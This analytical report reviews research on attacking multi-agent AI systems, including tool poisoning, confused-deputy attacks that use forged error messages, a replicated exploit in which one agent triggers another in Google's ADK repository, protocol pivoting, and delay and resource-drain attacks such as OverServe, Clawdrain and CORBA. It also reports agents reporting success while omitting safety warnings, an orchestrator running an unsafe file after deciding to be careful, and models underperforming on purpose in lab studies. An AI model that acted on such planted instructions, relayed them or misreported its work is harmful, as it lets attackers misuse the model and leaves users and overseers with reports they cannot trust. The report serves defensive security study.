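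The magazine also reports that 82 per cent were malicious in the first version OX Security saw. If that is typical, rug pulls account for a minority of malicious tools, and comparing fingerprints would miss most of the rest.

OX Security sells protection against such attacks, and other companies have disputed its judgement before. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* covers an earlier report in which OX claimed that MCP had a fundamental flaw that let attackers run commands. Anthropic replied that the behaviour required the user's explicit permission and was not a valid vulnerability. The same kind of judgement about how to classify a weakness affects how many tools a scanner flags.

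Kraishan's independent count is far lower. He scanned the code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness and found no tool poisoning. With a sample that large, the true rate of the kind his scanner can detect is probably below 0.027 per cent. But the scanner looks for known patterns of wording, so it would miss disguised instructions. Kraishan checked samples of its other findings by hand for accuracy, but there were no poisoning findings to check. A third of the servers in the registry had no code he could scan.

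Padilla tested live internet servers in July 2026 and listed 47 of 414, or 11 per cent, under tool poisoning. His category is much broader than Kraishan's because, besides hidden instructions, it includes servers whose tool list an outsider could alter and servers that changed their tools during a session without notice. A careless developer could cause either of those problems, so the 47 servers are not necessarily malicious.

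Carelessness seems to be much more common than poisoning. Kraishan estimates that 6.8 per cent of the servers he scanned were exposed to the network without proper protection, usually because of unsafe default settings. A server's popularity, measured by how many users had starred it on GitHub, had almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses he found.

The gap between flaws and attacks is just as large for skills. *ToxicSkills*, by another security company, Snyk, found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills, 36.82 per cent of those it scanned, but confirmed only 76 malicious payloads, or about two for every 100 skills. The security company Straiker classed about 5 per cent of the skills it analysed on one marketplace, ClawHub, as malicious or in a dangerous grey area.

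Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* reports that 91 per cent of the malicious skills Snyk confirmed combined harmful code with injected instructions. This is consistent with OX Security's finding that no flagged skill ran code on installation, because a skill's instructions can direct the agent to run harmful code later, during a task.

A registry where few malicious servers have been found may still be easy for attackers to get into. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) summarises research in which malicious servers were cheap to make and hard to detect, and user studies in which people struggled to recognise them. OX Security says that 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server from its researchers without review.

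### Fragments spread over several tools

Even a careful check of each tool can miss an attack whose parts are harmless on their own. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) built such an attack in *Collaborative Shadows* for a centralised system in which each worker has some tools of its own and shares others with the team.

The attacker splits a harmful program into fragments and hides each in a different tool. When a worker calls one of these tools, the tool does its normal job but adds an encrypted fragment to the result, which the worker stores in its memory. One fragment, hidden in a shared tool, also steals any data the worker sends to that tool. The attacker writes the instruction that starts the whole task and includes a plausible extra sub-task that leads the worker with the sensitive data to call the shared tool. Once the task is over, the attacker collects the fragments from the workers'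 memories, decrypts them, puts them in order and runs the program.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack with five models on two sets of 100 tasks, one involving databases and the other involving teams of specialists. It succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of attempts, and the workers' accuracy on their tasks never fell by more than five percentage points. When the researchers kept the poisoned tools but used the original instructions, the success rate was close to zero, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to trigger the attack. On much harder tasks, success fell to between 51 and 77 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to the models' difficulty with the tasks, which often kept them from calling the right tools.

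This attacker must compromise several tools, write the user's instruction, read the workers' memories afterwards and be able to run the finished program. Someone with that much access could probably steal the data more simply. The agents only move the fragments into memory, and the attacker has to combine them.

The experiment also tested only data theft, in a single topology and without defences. But it shows that inspecting each tool separately for a complete harmful program can fail, because no single tool contains one. A reviewer who looked at the tools' results might still be suspicious of the unreadable text at the end of some of them.

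## What a sabotage request is

A sabotage request is a sub-task request that an attacker designs to delay the shared task or worsen its result. Poisoned model files, backdoors and altered tool descriptions give an attacker influence over one agent. Sabotage requests extend that influence to agents the attacker doesn't control.

### Sender, purpose, effect and authority

In the report-writing example, the writing agent asks the orchestrator to have the data agent check the figures against a second source. The sender is the writing agent, although someone else may have caused it to write the message. The apparent purpose, meaning the one a reasonable recipient would infer, is accuracy.

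The actual effect of a request is what happens to the task if the orchestrator agrees to it. If the check takes five minutes and the writing agent waits for it, the report takes 27 minutes instead of 22. If the figures were already right, the extra five minutes don't improve the report.

The request also relies on authority its sender lacks. The writing agent can't give the data agent orders, but the orchestrator can, so the writing agent only needs to convince the orchestrator.

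A message is a sabotage request only if an attacker designed it to do harm. It still counts if it fails, for example because the orchestrator refuses it. The definition excludes an agent that works against its users for its own reasons, because no attacker is involved. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents have no such hidden agenda, though they cite laboratory studies in which models deliberately underperformed on tests.

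Several other things that go wrong in a shared task resemble sabotage requests.

| | Example in the report task | How it differs from a sabotage request |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The data agent reports growth of 12 per cent when the true figure is 2 | It is a result, and asks nobody to do anything |
| Honest but wasteful request | The checking agent asks for a second source for a well-established figure | No attacker designed it |
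| Prompt injection | A web page contains a hidden instruction to demand extra checks | It is a way of getting an instruction into an agent, which may then send a sabotage request |
| Openly harmful order | A message orders the data agent to delete the figures | The harm is plain from the wording |

In a single attack, a prompt injection may lead one agent to send a sabotage request, which may lead another agent to give a wrong answer. A planted agent or a model with a backdoor can also send a sabotage request without a prompt injection. Openly harmful orders may succeed too, since agents in the TAMAS benchmark seldom refused them, but a monitor can look for the harmful content.

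### Malicious delegators and malicious delegatees

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between malicious delegators, which do harm through the work they hand out, and malicious delegatees, which do harm through the work they accept. A compromised orchestrator that sends the data agent on a pointless search is a malicious delegator. If the data agent accepts a real assignment and returns doctored figures, it is a malicious delegatee, and it has sabotaged the task without sending a sabotage request.

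An agent can be both a delegator and a delegatee. The writing agent is a delegatee when it accepts the job of writing the report and a delegator when it asks for the figures to be sent back for checking. In the hop-by-hop systems described earlier, every agent in the middle of the chain has both roles.

An attacker can also exploit an agent's description of itself before the agent is given any work. In Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for delegation between agents, each agent publishes this description as a "card". *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a presentation on attacks against A2A, warns that text from an outside agent's card goes into the delegating agent's own instructions. The weakness resembles tool poisoning, except that the poisoned description belongs to an agent.

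Malicious delegators and delegatees have different kinds of leverage. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can stop junior crew from raising concerns. They suggest that an AI delegatee may be just as reluctant to challenge a request, because models tend to follow instructions and please whoever they are dealing with. A malicious delegator can exploit this reluctance directly. A malicious delegatee has less authority, but it controls what it reports about its work, and it can prompt the delegator to issue new orders by reporting that a step has failed.

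### Why recipients comply

Agents generally assume that a request from inside the system is legitimate. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) argues that multi-agent systems have nothing like the rules a web browser uses to keep an untrusted page away from the user's other data. The models can't reliably separate harmful input from harmless input, and they act on what other agents report without checking where it came from.

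Often the recipient of a request can't find out who started it or why. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to demand second checks, and the research agent copies it into its notes. The writing agent reads the notes and asks the orchestrator for a check. The orchestrator then assigns the check to the data agent in its own words, without mentioning the writing agent, its reasons or the web page. The data agent sees only a routine instruction from the orchestrator. Every message names its sender correctly, but the data agent can't see the attacker's part. Triedman and colleagues compare this to laundering.

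Even an agent that knew where a request came from might comply, because a request that breaks no rule falls within its zone of indifference, the range of instructions it follows without scrutiny. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a wide zone becomes more dangerous as chains of delegation lengthen. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a slightly wrong or harmful request can pass from A to C, with each agent forwarding it as an "unthinking router". They want designers to add "cognitive friction", so that an agent questions a permitted request, or asks a human about it, when it seems doubtful in context.

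Making agents slower to act on unexpected requests also hinders ordinary work, because most of those requests are legitimate. Files are sometimes locked and web pages sometimes move, so an orchestrator that ignored every report of a problem would fail at ordinary tasks. The attack that Triedman and colleagues tested relies on the orchestrator's need to act on such reports.

### The confused deputy

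A confused deputy is a trusted program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. Triedman and colleagues take the idea from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy and apply it to agents. In their experiments, no agent was compromised at the start, and the attacker controlled only a file or web page that the user asked the system to open.

The material contained a false error message, according to which the file's contents could be seen only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent reported the error to the orchestrator. The orchestrator treated it as information about the state of the task and told the code-running agent to run the file, an order the orchestrator had the authority to give and the attacker did not.

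Triedman and colleagues distinguish the data that agents exchange, such as the text of a document, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide which agent to call next, so an attacker who can forge it can steer the whole system. In their formal definition, a run of the system is a sequence of actions, each following from the output of the one before. A successful attack is a document that makes every later action one of the attacker's choosing:

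normal actions → an agent reads the document → the attacker's actions, until the run ends.

The experiments used three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. AutoGen was tested with three of its orchestrators: Magentic-One, which keeps a written record of the task; Selector, which is similar but keeps no record; and Round-Robin, which calls the agents in a fixed order. The agents ran on two OpenAI models and two Google models, although the Google models didn't work with CrewAI.

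In the main test, a web page directed the system to download a file containing the false error and a program that would give the attacker control of the computer. The researchers altered the code-running agent so that it recorded any attempt to run the program and then stopped. They tested two wordings of the user's request with three styles of error message, running each combination ten times. Each figure in the table covers these 60 runs and shows how often the system tried to run the attacker's program.

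| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues summarise these results as average success rates of 45 to 64 per cent. That doesn't match their figures for individual models, whose simple averages range from about 49 per cent for MetaGPT to 77 per cent for Round-Robin. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, but their summary range is best treated as approximate.

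The attack's success rate depended on how it was delivered. When one web page held both the false error and the program, AutoGen ran the program in only 19 to 22 per cent of trials, depending on the orchestrator. A screenshot of the redirecting page, with no machine-readable text, worked in 27 to 36 per cent. When a malicious file was already on the user's computer, the rate was 58 to 77 per cent for AutoGen and CrewAI but 3 per cent for MetaGPT.

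In another test, on CrewAI, researchers tried to make the agents collect personal information and send it to the attacker. With GPT-4o running every agent, the attack worked in 37 per cent of attempts when it came from a local file and 27 per cent when it came from a web page. Changing only the orchestrator's model from GPT-4o-mini to the stronger GPT-4o raised the success rate in all four comparisons. The researchers think a more capable orchestrator is better at completing an attack with many steps.

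### Why refusals did not protect the system

Triedman and colleagues also openly ordered the systems to run malicious code. GPT-4o refused 72 per cent of the time and never ran it. GPT-4o-mini refused 86 per cent of the time and ran it in 6 per cent of attempts. But when given the false error instead, systems built on these two models tried to run the attacker's program in 43 to 100 per cent of trials. A model's record of refusing harmful orders was therefore a poor guide to how a system built on it would behave.

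This is partly because the models didn't recognise the false error as a harmful order. But in some runs an agent did object, and the system went ahead anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it.

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them. The orchestrator then gave the order to run the code. In another CrewAI run, the orchestrator itself judged that running the file might be unsafe and decided to find a safe way to read it. It made a dummy file to practise on, noticed that this wasn't the file the user wanted, then went back to the real file and ran it.

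A refusal in these systems stopped only one agent from taking one step, and the orchestrator still had to find another way to finish the task. Suppose an orchestrator offers a harmful job to three agents in turn, and each refuses 86 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three refuse in 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86, or about 64 per cent of cases, so the job goes ahead in the other 36 per cent. Real agents that share a model won't refuse independently, and Triedman and colleagues don't report how often refusals failed in this way. A refusal would protect the whole team only if the system then barred every agent from doing the job.

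The experiments leave some doubt about sabotage. The models are several generations old, and the attacker wanted to take over a computer, which is a much bolder aim than causing a five-minute delay. Models would probably refuse a needless check less often than a program that gives an attacker control of the computer, but these experiments didn't include such a check. Later sections cover the tests that measured delay and loss of quality.

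Triedman and colleagues also claim to have found a new kind of attack, distinct from prompt injection. This report counts it as prompt injection because it places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent acts on it. When they tried three earlier prompt-injection templates on the same systems, these succeeded in 0 to 1 per cent of runs. The comparison may show that a plausible error message works better than a generic command.

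### A public agent that could call a privileged one

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two groups of AI agents that Google was using in the public code repository for its Agent Development Kit, a package for building agents. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which specialises in AI security.

Anyone could reach the agents in the first group. When an outsider proposed a change to the code, a triage agent read the proposal, added labels and posted a comment. The agents in the second group had more power and were meant only for the project's maintainers, who could start an agent by posting a comment that began with its name. The software checked that the commenter had the right status.

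The flaw was that the triage agent posted as "adk-bot", an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so its comments could pass the check meant for trusted humans. An outsider who controlled the wording of a comment could therefore give orders to the restricted agents.

Lisichkin tested the idea in a replica of the repository. At first the triage agent ignored his planted instructions because its own instructions were to follow the project's contribution guidelines. He then rewrote the request so that asking for an automated review looked like a step those guidelines required. The triage agent posted the comment, and a restricted agent started and followed the instructions in it.

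That agent had fewer limits than its designers intended, because nobody had restricted it to a list of approved commands. It could run any command and expose its access token. The token didn't allow changes to the code, but an attacker could use it to edit maintainers' comments and submit reviews in an official bot's name. Lisichkin showed how to use this access to make a malicious change look as if a maintainer had requested a review and the bot had approved it.

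In *I'll just call you*, his abstract for the security conference DEF CON 34, Lisichkin writes that the effect looked almost boring at first because an outsider could only influence a comment. The comment mattered because another agent would read it and act on it. The comment also has the features of a sabotage request, because a trusted account asks for a standard review and the restricted agent uses its authority to spoil the review process.

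Google received the report on 2 June 2026 and accepted it the next day. In July it declined to pay a reward, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change, and Google doesn't reward supply-chain attacks that depend on deceiving a person. It gave Lisichkin an honourable mention and made the repository harder to attack.

Over the weekend after Lisichkin's first discovery, the project added new agents with a similar weakness. One analysed any issue an outsider posted, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted person posted a particular command. The first agent also posted as adk-bot, so an outsider could get it to post the command. Lisichkin found that the fixing agent could then expose credentials for the bot's account and for a Google Cloud project. He reported this on 5 June, and by 2 July the affected workflows were gone. Google again judged the impact smaller than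 it first appeared, because code went through a further internal import and review before reaching Google's own codebase.

Pillar Security calls this the first real-world case of one agent exploiting another in production. That claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since Lisichkin tested the hand-off in his replica and didn't attack the live project. But other people had already made the live triage agent post text they chose, and Google accepted both reports and changed the repository. The weakness was real, but neither Lisichkin nor Google describes an attacker using it to do damage.

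### Requests that cross from one protocol to another

A single agent might use MCP to call tools, A2A to delegate work, and a third protocol to find or negotiate with outside agents. *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone. An attacker can therefore enter through one protocol and use the trust between protocols to reach abilities that only another offers, which Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting.

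*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It describes an attack that begins with an instruction planted in something an agent reads. The agent calls an internal service through MCP, then delegates a task to another agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Each protocol may work as designed while the attacker's request moves through all of them.

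The draft presents this as a pattern that needs further analysis and reports no test of the full chain. Mohiuddin's scanner for MCP flaws was tested only on servers built for the test.

The flaws Mohiuddin found in real systems support a narrower claim. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations fixed a weakness he found in their MCP servers. The servers accepted a web address from an agent and fetched it without checking where it led, so whoever steered the agent could reach private systems behind the server. A public advisory confirms Google's fix, rates the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10 and credits Mohiuddin. The details of the other fixes come mostly from him.

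In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake, and he treats the fixes as confirmation. The fixes are decent evidence for that prediction, but not for a malicious request passing from one agent to a more privileged one, because the flaw was in how each server checked addresses. The server is still a confused deputy, since it uses its own position on the network to fetch what an outsider could not.

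Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, thinks protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. He has a strong case, because the chain in Mohiuddin's draft and Lisichkin's attack both start with planted text, and a defence that reliably stopped agents from obeying such text would stop both.

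But no such defence exists yet, and passing the request on changes what a defender has to check. Lisichkin's restricted agent ignored comments from strangers, but the attack worked because the comment came from a collaborator, so a filter on outside material wouldn't have inspected it. Stopping prompt injection also wouldn't deal with an agent that an attacker had planted or trained to misbehave. Vervier's description fits how these two attacks begin, but a sabotage request can begin in other ways.

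### Hard cases for the definition

A checking agent might ask for a second source for every figure, however trivial. If it does so because an honest developer gave it overcautious instructions, the agent is faulty and its requests are merely wasteful. The same requests are sabotage requests if an attacker put the demand in the description of one of the agent's tools.

An orchestrator can at least judge whether a check is worth making. Under the trade-off introduced earlier, success minus λ times cost, suppose a five-minute check raises the chance of a correct report from 90 to 92 per cent, a gain of 0.02. For a user whose λ is 0.01 per minute, the penalty is 0.05, so the check isn't worth making. For a more patient user, whose λ is 0.002, the penalty is only 0.01, so it is worth making. This calculation can identify a wasteful check but not a malicious one, because the result is the same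 whoever wrote the agent's instructions. The cognitive friction that Tomašev and colleagues recommend makes the problem slightly worse, since a malicious agent in a team that values questions can pass off its delays as diligence.

The agent that relays a sabotage request may be honest. When the orchestrator in Triedman and colleagues' experiments asked the code-running agent to run a file, it was trying to help the user. An honest orchestrator that passed on a needless check would also be trying to help. Under the definition, its request would still be a sabotage request because of the attacker's design, but the orchestrator would be a confused deputy, not a malicious agent. Replacing it with another copy might change nothing, since the new one would read the same false report. Anyone investigating the damage has to trace the request back to where the attacker's influence entered.

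The hardest case is a set of requests that are each harmless but together delay the task. Suppose three agents send the data agent extra work just as the writing agent is about to start. The requests are for a second source, figures in euros, and a clearer table. Each takes five minutes and would improve the report a little. If the data agent does them one after another while the writing agent waits, the report takes 37 minutes instead of 22.

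Three honest agents could cause that delay by accident, which would be a planning problem rather than sabotage. If an attacker arranged for the requests to arrive together, the definition has to apply to the whole set, because the harm comes from their combination. Each request is then part of the sabotage, even though a recipient that examined it alone would be right to find nothing wrong with it.

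Lisichkin draws a similar lesson from the Google case. The public triage agent and the review agent reserved for maintainers were each reasonable to build, but the connection between them created a danger that someone checking either agent alone could easily miss.

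## How sabotage requests delay a task

A sabotage request can delay a task by adding needless work to a step that other steps depend on, sending finished work back for another check, triggering a growing number of further requests, or blocking an agent from doing useful work. The length of the delay depends on the task's plan as well as the amount of extra work.

### Needless work on the critical path

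The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and it sets the earliest time a task can finish. For the 22-minute report, it consists of research (10 minutes), writing (8) and checking (4). The data agent's 6-minute step runs alongside the research, so it has 4 minutes of slack, meaning it can take 4 minutes longer without delaying the report.

Suppose a malicious agent persuades the orchestrator to order extra work on the figures, and the work takes 10 minutes. The data agent now needs 16 minutes, and the report takes

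max(10, 16) + 8 + 4 = 28 minutes.

The 10 extra minutes delay the report by 6, because the step has 4 minutes of slack. In general, extra work on one step delays the task by the length of the work minus the slack, or not at all if the slack is larger. Research, writing and checking have no slack, so 10 extra minutes on any of them would delay the report by the full 10.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey attacks that slow down AI systems, from driverless cars to chatbots, in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. They argue that the factor by which an attack multiplies one component's work is a poor guide to the harm it does to the whole system, because the harm also depends on that component's share of the critical path and on how much slack there is. In the report example, tripling the data agent's time from 6 to 18 minutes lengthens the whole job by 36 per cent, while tripling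 the writing agent's time from 8 to 24 minutes lengthens it by 73 per cent.

An attacker who wants to delay a task benefits from knowing the plan, because extra work on a step with slack may not delay the whole task. A compromised orchestrator has the plan and can add work to steps with no slack. A compromised worker usually sees only its own part, so it may slow a step that has slack. It can still delay the task by targeting the final step, which is always on the critical path.

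Extra work that fits within the slack still does harm. The user pays for the tokens, and the task has less slack left to absorb ordinary problems. If a needless search uses up the data agent's 4 spare minutes, a broken link that adds another 3 minutes will delay the report by 3 minutes, when the spare time would otherwise have covered it.

### Repeated checks

A check can do more damage when it sends work back to an earlier step. Suppose a malicious checking agent rejects the finished report over trivial wording. If the rewrite takes as long as the first draft, the writing agent needs another 8 minutes and the checking agent another 4, so the report takes 34 minutes instead of 22. A second rejection brings the total to 46 minutes.

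A malicious agent can also delay a task by objecting late. A correction that takes the data agent 3 minutes doesn't delay the report if another agent asks for it as soon as the figures are ready, because the research is still under way. But if a malicious agent holds back the same objection until the report has passed its check, the correction, rewrite and recheck add 15 minutes.

Xie and colleagues tested how one overcautious agent affects a team. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the researchers put one malicious agent in a random position. It played a meticulous colleague who raised side issues, added detail and insisted on exhaustive verification. The researchers designed this attack to make the team use far more resources while leaving the answer about as good. They designed the study's other three attacks to make the answer worse.

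The researchers tested each condition on 100 questions from each of six test sets. The table gives the results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Topology | Tokens per question, no attack | Tokens per question, delaying agent | Increase | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, delaying agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer | 6,502.5 | 10,940.7 | 68% | 85% | 83% |
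| Centralised | 1,800.1 | 2,389.2 | 33% | 76% | 74% |
| Layered | 983.6 | 1,505.3 | 53% | 84% | 87% |

Token use rose on all six test sets, by 45 to 68 per cent in peer-to-peer teams, 15 to 35 per cent in centralised teams and 30 to 83 per cent in layered ones. The changes in accuracy on MMLU are small enough to be chance, which can easily move a score by three or four points when there are only 100 questions. The largest fall in accuracy on any test set, 7 points on programming problems in the peer-to-peer team, could also be chance.

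The peer-to-peer team used about 4,400 extra tokens per question, compared with fewer than 600 for each of the other two teams. Its agents read one another's messages, so a long message from one gives all the others more to read and answer. That may explain the difference, although the peer-to-peer team also used far more tokens without an attack.

Xie and colleagues say that their attacks prolong response times, but they report token counts, which are only a proxy for time. A model writes tokens one at a time but can read many at once, so the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time. Agents that work in parallel can also use many tokens without delaying the task. A 68 per cent rise in tokens might therefore mean a much smaller rise in waiting time, or a larger one if the extra discussion holds up every later step.

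### Checks that never end

Even truthful answers can keep a check going indefinitely. Suppose the writing agent asks the orchestrator to confirm that the figures are final before it starts writing, but the figures come from a database that people update every few minutes. Each time the orchestrator asks, the data agent correctly answers that the figures are not final, and the writing agent keeps waiting.

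*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack of this kind. Several agents worked together to build it, but each victim was a single agent working alone for a business software provider. Customers pay the provider a subscription, while the provider pays for each use of the model, so a customer who keeps an agent busy costs the provider money.

The attacker is a customer who supplies an extra tool and adds a sentence to an ordinary request. In one test, the agent had to create a team message channel and post a message there. The attacker's tool reported whether the staff directory had finished synchronising, and the added sentence asked the agent to confirm that it had. Each call ended normally and returned the true status. Synchronisation never finished while other users kept changing the directory, so the agent kept checking long after it had created the channel.

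With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B as the victim, tool calls in this test rose from 5 to 200, the test's limit. The largest increase was in another test, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made about 2,720 requests to other software instead of 29, or 94 times as many. Across five sets of office tasks, the average increase was about 19-fold for Qwen and 4-fold for Sonnet 5. Yu and colleagues chose the tasks and searched for attacks that worked well on them, so these averages are not estimates of a typical attack's effect.

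In one command-line task, Sonnet 5 normally finished in about 22 seconds, but under attack it ran for 1,200 seconds, the maximum allowed. Yu and colleagues selected that attacked run for the comparison, so it may not show the typical delay. The agents completed the original job in every attacked run, so a provider that checked only the result would have found nothing wrong.

Yu and colleagues ran comparisons using Qwen and a 40-turn limit to find out which parts of the attack mattered. Every condition in the table included a request for confirmation that synchronisation had finished.

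| Condition | Total tool calls | Calls to the status tool |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful tool, no new updates | 5 | 1 |
| Truthful tool, ten updates and then none | 37 | 33 |
| Truthful tool, continuous updates | 40 | 36 |
| Tool that always reports "pending" | 40 | 36 |
| Truthful tool that checks only the version it first saw | 22 | 18 |

The truthful tool kept the agent busy for as long as a tool that always reported "pending", so an attacker doesn't need false status reports to cause this kind of delay. Both versions reached the limit, however, and a false report might have kept the agent going longer if there had been no limit. The attacker still hides the purpose of the request, but a monitor that checked every status report against the facts would find no errors.

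The attack works only while its condition stays unmet. When the updates stopped after ten, the agent eventually got its confirmation and finished normally. It also finished when the tool checked only the version of the directory from the first call, even though newer updates were still waiting. Without the sentence asking for confirmation, the agent never called the tool. Yu and colleagues simulated the updates, and in their threat model the attacker doesn't control them, so a real attacker would have to find a service that updates often enough.

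An open-ended instruction can cause the same problem with no attacker involved. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes two weeks in early 2026 when twenty researchers worked with and tried to break a group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI assistants, and had their own email accounts. One agent, told to check email and respond when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had specified when to stop.

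Shapira and colleagues first asked the agent to devise its own way to track its replies, and eventually limited it to unread messages. By default, OpenClaw also prompts each agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention, so an error like this can recur 48 times a day without anyone sending a request. The researchers wanted to show that failures can happen, not measure how often, and they had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendations. Still, endless repetition is hard to treat as a sign of sabotage when an error can also cause it.

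### Long chains of tool calls

A compromised tool can also withhold its result until an agent completes many needless steps. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered MCP servers to divide a simple request into stages. At each stage, the server required the agent to write a long, useless text and to try again if the text was incomplete. After the last stage, the server returned the correct result.

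The experiment used six models in a simulator, with one agent and one tool for each request. The attack caused the largest increase in tokens written by Mistral Large. On one of the two test sets, it raised the model's average from 87 tokens per request to 57,255, or 658 times as many.

That ratio is so high mainly because Mistral Large normally wrote so few tokens. On the same test set, Seed-32B wrote 90,298 tokens under attack, considerably more than Mistral Large, but this was only 95 times its normal 950. Depending on the model and test set, 76 to 96 per cent of requests produced both the long chain of calls and a correct answer.

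In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack in a full installation of OpenClaw, using commercial models and paying the actual charges. They put the attack in a skill and presented the extra stages as a security check that the data provider required. At the strongest setting, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro processed 218,697 input tokens per request instead of 13,337, and the cost rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents.

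The three models responded differently. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a short program to produce the useless text, so the number of tokens it read stayed at just under three times the normal level even when the attack demanded more text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read about five times as many tokens as normal at the strongest setting and failed to return the expected result, although the attack was intended only to waste resources. Gemini never wrote more than about 1,300 tokens per request, and most of its extra token use came from rereading the growing conversation at every stage.

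The highest increase in Clawdrain, about 16-fold, can't be compared directly with the 658-fold increase in *Beyond Max Tokens*, which counts tokens written and starts from a very small number. Clawdrain counts tokens read, and even a normal OpenClaw request involves thousands of them because the model reads its instructions and list of skills each time.

Dong and colleagues also timed two example runs. The attack added 56 seconds to a Gemini run that used about nine times as many tokens as normal, and 24 seconds to a DeepSeek run that used about three times as many. In the report example, an extra 56 seconds on the data agent's step would fit within its slack and not delay the report. On the writing agent's step, it would make the report about 4 per cent later. A large rise in token use can therefore cost a lot of money while causing very little delay.

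These attacks all targeted one agent working alone. An orchestrator might reduce the damage by giving the job to another worker when the first takes too long. It might also increase the damage by waiting, or by reading the worker's long record of calls. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

### Requests that lead to more requests

In a team, a request can lead its recipient to send requests of its own. Suppose a malicious agent asks for a claim in the report to be verified. The agent that accepts the job asks for three supporting checks, each of those leads to three more, and this continues through four further levels. The total is

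1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 requests.

In general, if each request leads to b others through d further levels, and b is more than 1, the total is

(b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

The delay depends on how many agents share the work. If each request takes a minute and there are enough agents to handle a whole level at once, all 121 requests take 5 minutes. If the data agent has to handle them one after another, they take 121 minutes, and any real work waits in the same queue. Both cases use about the same number of tokens.

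Two-thirds of the requests are in the last level, so stopping one level earlier would leave only 40. Keeping the last level but having each request lead to two others instead of three would reduce the total to 31. If half of all requests led to another one, the chain would soon die out, with an average total of 2. The attacker therefore depends on honest agents asking for more work, and may do best with a task such as fact-checking, where each answer raises further questions.

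This calculation shows how fast requests could multiply, but none of the experiments described here measured plausible requests multiplying this way. The closest one tested an attack in which each affected agent passes the same message to its neighbours.

### Blocking

The simplest way to block a task is to withhold a result. If the research agent never returns its notes, the writing agent can't start. A malicious request can also make honest agents wait for one another. For example, the orchestrator might agree to have the research agent wait for the final figures before choosing its sources, and the data agent wait for the sources before finalising the figures. Each instruction is reasonable on its own, but together they stop the task until something like a time limit ends the wait.

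Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, designed a blocking attack that spreads. They represent a multi-agent system as a graph, in which each agent is a point and a link joins two agents that can exchange messages. The attacker sends one agent, a, a message P. The agent counts as blocked if, from some time t₀ onwards, it gives only a useless response, R:

a(P) = R at every time t ≥ t₀.

The attack continues because the response R works as a new copy of the message P. The agent reads its own response at the next step and stays blocked. Its neighbours also read the response and start producing their own copies. In the formal model, every agent that the message can reach through the links becomes blocked after a finite number of steps, d.

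If every agent passes the message on immediately, d is the number of links between an agent and where the attack began. In the centralised version of the report task, an attack that began with the writing agent would block the orchestrator after one step and all the other workers after two. In a peer-to-peer version where every agent can message every other agent, it would block the whole team after one step.

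Real models don't always pass the message on, so the attack didn't always block the whole team in the experiments. The researchers built teams with two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, and four models from OpenAI and Google. They ran each combination ten times and started the attack with a randomly chosen agent. When all the agents could see a shared conversation, the attack blocked an average of 63 to 100 per cent of the agents in teams of three, depending on the model and framework. In teams of ten, it blocked 30 to 92 per cent.

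The researchers compared CORBA with a simpler attack that tried to make agents repeat an action and persuade others to repeat it too. In the shared conversations, the simpler attack sometimes did better. Against a team of five agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo in AutoGen, it blocked 74 per cent of them, while CORBA blocked 22 per cent. In teams of ten, CORBA reached its peak faster, after 1.9 turns compared with 3.4 to 4.1 for the simpler attack. But the 1.9 figure was identical for every model and framework, so it probably reflects how messages spread in the test more than the models themselves.

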